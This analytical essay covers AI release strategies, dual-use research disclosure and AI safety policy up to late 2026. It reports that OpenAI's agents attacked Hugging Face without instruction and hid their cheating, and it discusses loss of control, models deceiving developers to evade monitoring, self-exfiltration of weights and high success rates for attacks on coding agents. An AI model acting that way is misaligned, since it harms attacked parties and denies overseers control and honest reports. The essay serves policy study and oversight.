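When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, it described its release plan as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the usual term in computer security for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had made four versions and at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others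 by email and automate abuse. It released a larger version in May, another in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the first. In the meantime, four outside research groups studied the withheld models under legal agreements or through a controlled interface.

OpenAI also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found no direct misuse of GPT-2 but some discussion of misusing it, which it attributed to press coverage. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring reveals much less about governments and sophisticated criminals.

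The lack of visible misuse does not show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to criminals. OpenAI was also not the only group that could decide whether to publish such a model. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt it and published their version, partly to show that a malicious person could do the same. A student in Munich, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Within a year, different people had decided to release nearly the same model in stages, publish it in full, or withhold it.

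A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### A paper without its method

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new drugs, had not considered how people might misuse its software until a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited it to speak on the subject. As an experiment, its scientists had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more poisonous.

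Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022, but withheld the details of their method from everyone except the reviewers. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute behind the conference, approved the text before the team submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut further details. After five months of these checks, the journal published the paper by accident, before anyone had told the team. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team also decided not to narrow down the list of molecules or test any of them.

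A poison can't be patched the way a software flaw can, so the paper could help defenders mainly by alerting them. It led to a White House briefing by the authors, a call from the FBI, and an invitation for Ekins to a workshop connected with the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The warning was probably more useful because specialists in the field had missed the danger. But the paper also reached anyone who might want to copy the experiment, and the details it left out would not have stopped a skilled chemist for long, since the software resembled freely available programs.

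It is less clear how alarming the result was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. She thought regulation based on this study could be premature. A later review of cancer-drug research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such software, but that nobody made the molecules to test whether they were toxic.

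Ekins has since asked whether the paper should have been published. He recommends that researchers weigh the benefits and risks before they start, when they can still decide not to do the work.

### Redesigned toxins and tiered access

Companies that make DNA to order check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to design disguised versions of a known toxin on a computer. Nearly all of them passed the screening at four DNA companies, according to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2025). When the three took their paper to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

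They followed the advice for two years. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the screening software. The paper appeared in Science in October 2025, after the improvements were in wide use.

The team then had to decide how much to reveal. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full transparency so that scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. The team compromised by publishing the paper and sorting the data and code into tiers by hazard. A scientist who wants the restricted material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and explains who she is and what she intends to do. If a committee of experts approves, she signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS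 can declassify material once the risk has passed. An endowment from the team pays for the system. Microsoft believes that Science is the first leading journal to accept such an arrangement.

Publication made sense here because people could patch the screening software, though not the toxin itself. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* concedes that the comparison with software security is imperfect, since the team was looking for weaknesses that nobody was known to have exploited.

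In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre treats the team's refusal to publish its software as further evidence that such defences are weak, because they depend on attackers not seeing how they work. He is right that the new screening does not solve the problem completely, but an imperfect defence whose details stay secret is still useful against the many attackers who could not work out its gaps for themselves.

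### Training without viral data

Developers of AI for biology can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The team behind ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins. The team behind Evo 2, which models genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that both models performed poorly on tests involving the missing viruses.

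The protection was partial. To study the risk, some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, which restored part of what it lacked. Others could do the same for worse reasons. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that as long as the material remains on the web, anyone can add it back to an open model.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data before developers can get it, using five levels of restriction. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0 and stay open, while level 4 would cover data from which a model might learn how to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Approved scientists would analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system and take away only results that someone had checked. They could not take away a model trained on the most hazardous material. The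 restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and scientists would need to share data quickly.

The proposal focuses on new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. It also assumes that a model needs closely related data to learn a dangerous skill. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may be wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can infer the rest from open data, the levels will need revision.

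### Hacking models for selected users

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but let the companies in Project Glasswing use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals had an equally good hacking tool.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a much wider public, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities, though OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to expand access through a programme called Daybreak.

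Anthropic's approach keeps the model from criminals who might misuse it with a clever prompt, but also from a small hospital that could use it to find the holes in its network. OpenAI's approach lets the hospital use a powerful model, but not for its most advanced security work. It also depends on the model or its filters recognising an attack, which is difficult because a security engineer and an attacker may both ask for the flaws in the same program. Checking who the user is makes this easier. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how both companies do this in biology, through trusted-user programmes for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Science. NTI also published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter's guidance for developers.

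### Open weights and marginal risk

A company cannot undo an open-weight release the way it can lift a restriction. By releasing the weights, it also gives up the monitoring that exposed many of the known hacking operations.

These differences do not establish how much harm an open release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a test of this added harm, or marginal risk. It has six steps:

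1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though their findings may still be correct. For example, researchers might establish that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus without checking whether Wikipedia does too.

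Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They found that open models added considerable risk of sexual deepfakes, because people without any skill could use them to make images of a particular person. The models ran on ordinary laptops, so nobody could withdraw them, though websites could still remove the images and the specially adapted models that made them. For automated searches for software flaws, the researchers judged the added risk low, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI as well.

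The second judgement is out of date. It relied on there being no evidence that criminals had used open models this way, and on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. An open model as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos Preview would add far more risk than the open models of 2024 did, so the test would have to be applied again.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, finds that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with the alternatives. It also warns that comparing models only on the day of release is not enough, because users may later weaken a model's safeguards. It reserves the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones.

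The test also misses cumulative risk, because each release becomes part of the background for the next. Suppose 12 models come out one after another and each raises the risk by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up 80% higher (1.05¹² = 1.80). Comparing the risk after each release with its level at a fixed earlier date as well would reveal the total increase.

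Kapoor and colleagues also note that their test cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits. A developer could complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish.

### What a four-month delay achieves

A 2026 estimate puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is the same for a dangerous skill, a company that withholds a closed model delays general access to that skill by about four months. On that assumption, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders until August 2026, and OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra will give them until January 2027. But the gap could be much larger for hacking than for general ability, or it could be smaller.

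The value of a four-month delay depends on how quickly people can fix the problem. Suppose the owners of vulnerable computers repair a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After four months 41% are still open to attack (0.8⁴), and after a year only 7% (0.8¹²). The delay would then prevent a lot of harm, especially if power stations and hospitals made their repairs first. It would help much less against a virus whose vaccine takes five years, since four months is one fifteenth of that time.

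One company cannot lengthen the delay much by being stricter, because the developers of open models decide when to release them. If all those developers waited eight months longer, defenders would have a year. This is a practical reason for Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that a developer make the decision it would want the whole field to make, though a developer that waits alone loses users to those that don't wait.

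Withholding data may work for longer than withholding a model. A rival can match a closed model's general ability with more chips and better training, but it would have to do the experiments to match a dataset of laboratory measurements on dangerous viruses, unless models learn to infer the results, as Bloomfield and colleagues fear.

### What withholding costs

Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can check results that depended on them. Safety filters also hinder some legitimate research, such as simulating how people insult each other online. Tiered access partly solves the replication problem, because approved scientists can still repeat Wittmann and Horvitz's study. But applying for access takes longer than downloading, and a committee may turn away someone it does not recognise, such as a student at a little-known university.

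Restricting access also weakens outside scrutiny. Anyone with an open model's weights can examine it without permission, though some work, such as a full investigation of bias, also requires the training data, which developers of open models often keep private. Researchers who examine a closed model depend on the company for access and may worry about losing it if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release. IBBIS does something similar for one set of toxin data, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still made the main decisions about access to their hacking models.

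That leaves a great deal of power with a few companies, which is what people who fear Acemoglu's Corporation X want to avoid. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour, while open weights let other people make different choices and compete. This benefit is real but limited. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's open Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in early 2024, so most people can adapt such models but not create them. Open release also does little about the small number of companies that supply the chips.

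Secrecy can also conceal autonomous misbehaviour. Shevlane and Dafoe favour more caution in publishing, but they warn that outsiders can't hold laboratories accountable without knowing what they are working on. The Californian complaint alleges far more losses of control at OpenAI than the company has made public, which suggests that much may stay hidden. A company that routinely describes details as too dangerous to publish can use the same excuse to keep quiet about an embarrassing incident.

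Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold weights, working attack code and instructions, but rarely a reason to hide that an incident took place, what the company had asked the agent to do or whom it harmed. These two kinds of information are easy to separate. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, for example, gave nobody the model or the means to repeat the attack.

Someone who worries mainly about misbehaviour still has no simple reason to prefer open weights. If an open model turns out to hide its mistakes, researchers everywhere can study the fault, but the copies already in use keep running. The developer of a closed model with the same fault can retrain it or switch it off, but may also keep the discovery private.

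## How researchers engage with policy

An organisation that withholds a model restrains only itself. Researchers who want the same rule for every developer have to persuade governments. Since 2023 they have tried to do this through open letters, scientific assessments, testimony and work inside government testing institutes. Some laws now cover both misuse and loss of control, but the US government still refuses to slow AI development.

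### Open letters

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 drew attention mainly because of who signed it. TIME reported that the signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It included no specific policy measure, so people could sign it whether they feared terrorists or rogue systems. That November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety and set up a testing institute. The statement may have contributed to these steps, but ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention to AI.

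In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies listed dangers from misinformation to loss of control, and asked the companies not to punish staff who spoke out. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates. Neither the United States nor China has adopted such a ban.

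"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They mainly feared that AI systems would soon do AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them.

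*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening, when about one in ten Anthropic employees (546 people) had signed the letter, compared with one in 30 at OpenAI (350) and one in 50 at Google DeepMind (199). The proportions use LinkedIn employee numbers, which include non-researchers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of a few dissidents.

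Misuse has divided the companies more. Willison (2026) describes another letter from the same summer, in support of open-weight models, which Anthropic did not sign. Amodei responded that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights. Limits on open models would hurt some companies and help their rivals, whereas a slowdown that applied to everyone might leave each company's position roughly unchanged.

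AI company employees have also campaigned against misuse by their own government. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

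### Why companies ask for rules

Altman said after the July attack that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why no developer wants to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented scores below show how this could happen with two companies.

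| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A gains two points by racing, and the same is true of B. They therefore end up with four points each instead of eight. A penalty changes this only if a company expects to lose more than two points by racing:

**chance of detection × penalty > 2**

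If inspectors would catch a secret training run only one time in five, the penalty has to exceed ten points to deter it, compared with two points if they were certain to catch it. This is why the signatories wanted technical tools as well as a promise from each company.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too mild. He objected that it treated the possible destruction of civilisation as one more "emerging risk", and doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. He may be right, but a letter that said so would probably have lost many signatories, including some whose companies would have to carry out a slowdown.

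### Scientific assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The report has 26 pages on malicious use and eight on loss of control, but the difference in length is not a ranking. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, hacking and weapons, and researchers have much more evidence about some of these than about AI systems that nobody can control.

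The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly in August 2025, discusses misuse and loss of control together in its preliminary report of July 2026. It warns that alignment failures and security weaknesses make each other worse. For example, it cites tests in which attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time. An outsider who hijacks an agent is misusing it, but the owner may at first notice only that the agent has stopped following instructions. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also did not rank the risks. He said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophe "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

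The panel's September publication, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, deals only with loss of control and uses the Hugging Face attack as its main evidence. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the publication's distinction between ordinary error and misalignment. Making a system more capable usually helps if it makes mistakes through ignorance, but can make the problem worse if it is pursuing the wrong goal, because it gets better at achieving that goal.

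The panel defines loss of control broadly enough that OpenAI arguably lost control for several days in July. Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI did not lose control, because it still had a clear path to regaining it. Bengio also chairs that report, so a minister who reads both could easily think the evidence had changed when it was the definition that had.

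The September document does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it reviews options without recommending any. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is more dramatic, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which one incident cannot establish.

On the day the UN panel published, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The leaders of Finland and Norway organised the declaration and, Hindustan Times reports, want compulsory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail. The declaration was presumably ready before the panel published, so it is evidence that governments shared the panel's concern but not that the panel persuaded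 them. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, Business Standard reports.

### Testimony, testing and incident reports

Researchers who testify can answer lawmakers' questions directly. In July 2023 Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Amodei focused on misuse, warning that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Bengio and Russell also discussed systems that people could not control. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. A few weeks later the New York City Council heard from AI companies and people who had recently left them, according to the broadcaster KSAT.

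Researchers in government testing institutes can check some of what companies tell lawmakers. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and emphasised misuse of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Yet the institute's best-known finding of 2026 concerned agents that attacked real targets without being instructed to. A hacking test can reveal both kinds of risk, so an institute that puts misuse first may still find evidence of misbehaviour. In the United States, developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, but TVW reports that this is voluntary.

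Incident reports could show how common each kind of harm is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses the OECD's database of AI incidents, finds that misuse and crime are among the risks already more pronounced in practice. But the database relies on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about a fraud with thousands of victims than about an agent that misbehaved in a laboratory.

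The UN panel points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It suggests aviation as one model, where pilots and airlines report near misses as well as crashes, which lets investigators correct a fault before anyone dies. AI companies have less reason to volunteer such reports if a competitor or prosecutor can use them, so the law has to require the reports or protect the people who make them.

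### How the laws treat each risk

Three sets of rules for developers of the most capable models name both human misuse and autonomous misbehaviour as risks. None explicitly ranks them, but their definitions determine which harms the rules cover.

| | Misuse | Loss of control and autonomous harm | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Voluntary, but following it helps a developer to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act |
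| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapons | Cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from its developer's or user's control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU code has more risk categories for misuse than for autonomous misbehaviour, though an agent could also hack or manipulate people without instructions. SB 53 is stricter about autonomous hacking than about hacking that a person directs. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal supervises at each step seems to fall outside it. The definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

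Some of the duties mainly address one risk. The EU code suggests giving access only to vetted users at first, which makes misuse harder but does nothing about an agent that misbehaves inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from models they use internally, including models that get round oversight. This matters for autonomous misbehaviour because the July attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

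Testing, whistleblower protection, security for model weights and incident reporting address both misuse and autonomous misbehaviour. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. The EU code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

These rules could miss incidents like the July attack. It killed and injured nobody, so most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident would not apply. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents did hide their cheating, but the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute. A lower threshold would give regulators reports closer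 to those on near misses in aviation.

The lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. These orders can't repeal state laws, but federal lawyers can challenge the laws in court. The EU postponed some of its AI rules in July 2026, but the delay concerns high-risk uses, such as systems that help employers choose staff.

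### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators even if no one else did. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

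Trump rejected new guardrails within days, Axios reported. But on 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, its main provisions are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

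| What Amodei asked for | What had happened by early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Promises from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a voluntary accord that includes external auditors |
| Coordination on the pace of development | Public support from some company leaders, but no agreement to slow down |
| International cooperation | A US–China channel for AI incidents and a planned dialogue |

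The evaluators are the clearest success because two companies made a specific promise that outsiders can check. Advocacy may have had little to do with the US–China channel, which followed a summit that also covered trade and military matters.

The US government has been much more willing to restrict models that an adversary might misuse. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. In practice, this policy puts misuse first, because it controls who gets a powerful model but leaves the company free to build the next one, even though a misaligned model could do harm before anyone outside the company had access to it.

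The companies agreed about pace but disagreed about how much authority AI should have. By November Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang were arguing that people must keep control of AI development, and rivals accused Anthropic of being too willing to hand decisions to machines. Amodei called the accusation "absurd", according to Business Standard. He favours giving AI more autonomy in driving and drug discovery, but possibly limiting it when AI helps build its successors or does alignment research.

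### Money, large firms and exaggeration

Researchers at AI companies often own shares in them, so critics have reason to question their advice. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. A slowdown might preserve the lead of the companies already in front, though it would also delay new products and reduce income. NDTV reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Outsiders can judge a company researcher's claims better when the company publishes the evidence or gives independent evaluators access.

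TVW reports that some sceptics think warnings of doom could lead to rules that favour the largest firms. That risk depends on the rule. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license powerful models, which would make it more expensive to enter the market. By contrast, most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they place little burden on new companies. Limits on open weights are a greater danger to competition, because small firms build products on models they could not afford to train. The sceptics' objection may therefore apply more to policies against misuse than to rules about reporting a company's own rogue agents.

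Scientists can also lose credibility by exaggerating. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The median was 10% for only one version of the question, which also covered severe disempowerment, and 5% for the general version. Scher indicated that his figure was rough, but a hostile politician could use the difference to dismiss the rest of his argument.

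Lawmakers who remember only the "two or three years" in Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks may conclude that the danger was imaginary. The 2025 laboratory trial did not show that AI helped novices complete the core tasks, but it was too small to refute the warning, which also concerned what AI might make possible. A warning is easier to defend later if it specifies who would gain what ability, and what evidence would show that they had not gained it.

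### What worked for nuclear scientists

In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the atomic bomb project signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition went through army channels, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Like "Pacing the Frontier", the petition came from experts, but its signatories had no reliable way to reach the person who would decide.

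The Pugwash conferences gave scientists better access to governments. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately in Pugwash, a Canadian village, and many later participants advised their governments. The meetings also produced technical proposals, and in 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. Their governments still could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

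The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. In his account, the scientists' influence depended heavily on access to Soviet leaders, who could act quickly once convinced. Their influence is hard to separate from other causes, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and public anger about radioactive fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular.

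This history supports the request in "Pacing the Frontier" for technical tools, because a government that already wants an agreement will need a way to check that others are keeping it. AI researchers could develop methods to verify the size and purpose of a training run without exposing a company's secrets. Inspectors can look for the data centres and enormous amounts of electricity that large training runs need, but they could more easily miss an improvement in training methods.

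An agreement against the misuse of AI would be harder to verify than one against autonomous misbehaviour, since inspectors can't find every computer on which someone runs an open model. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar problem. It has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it.
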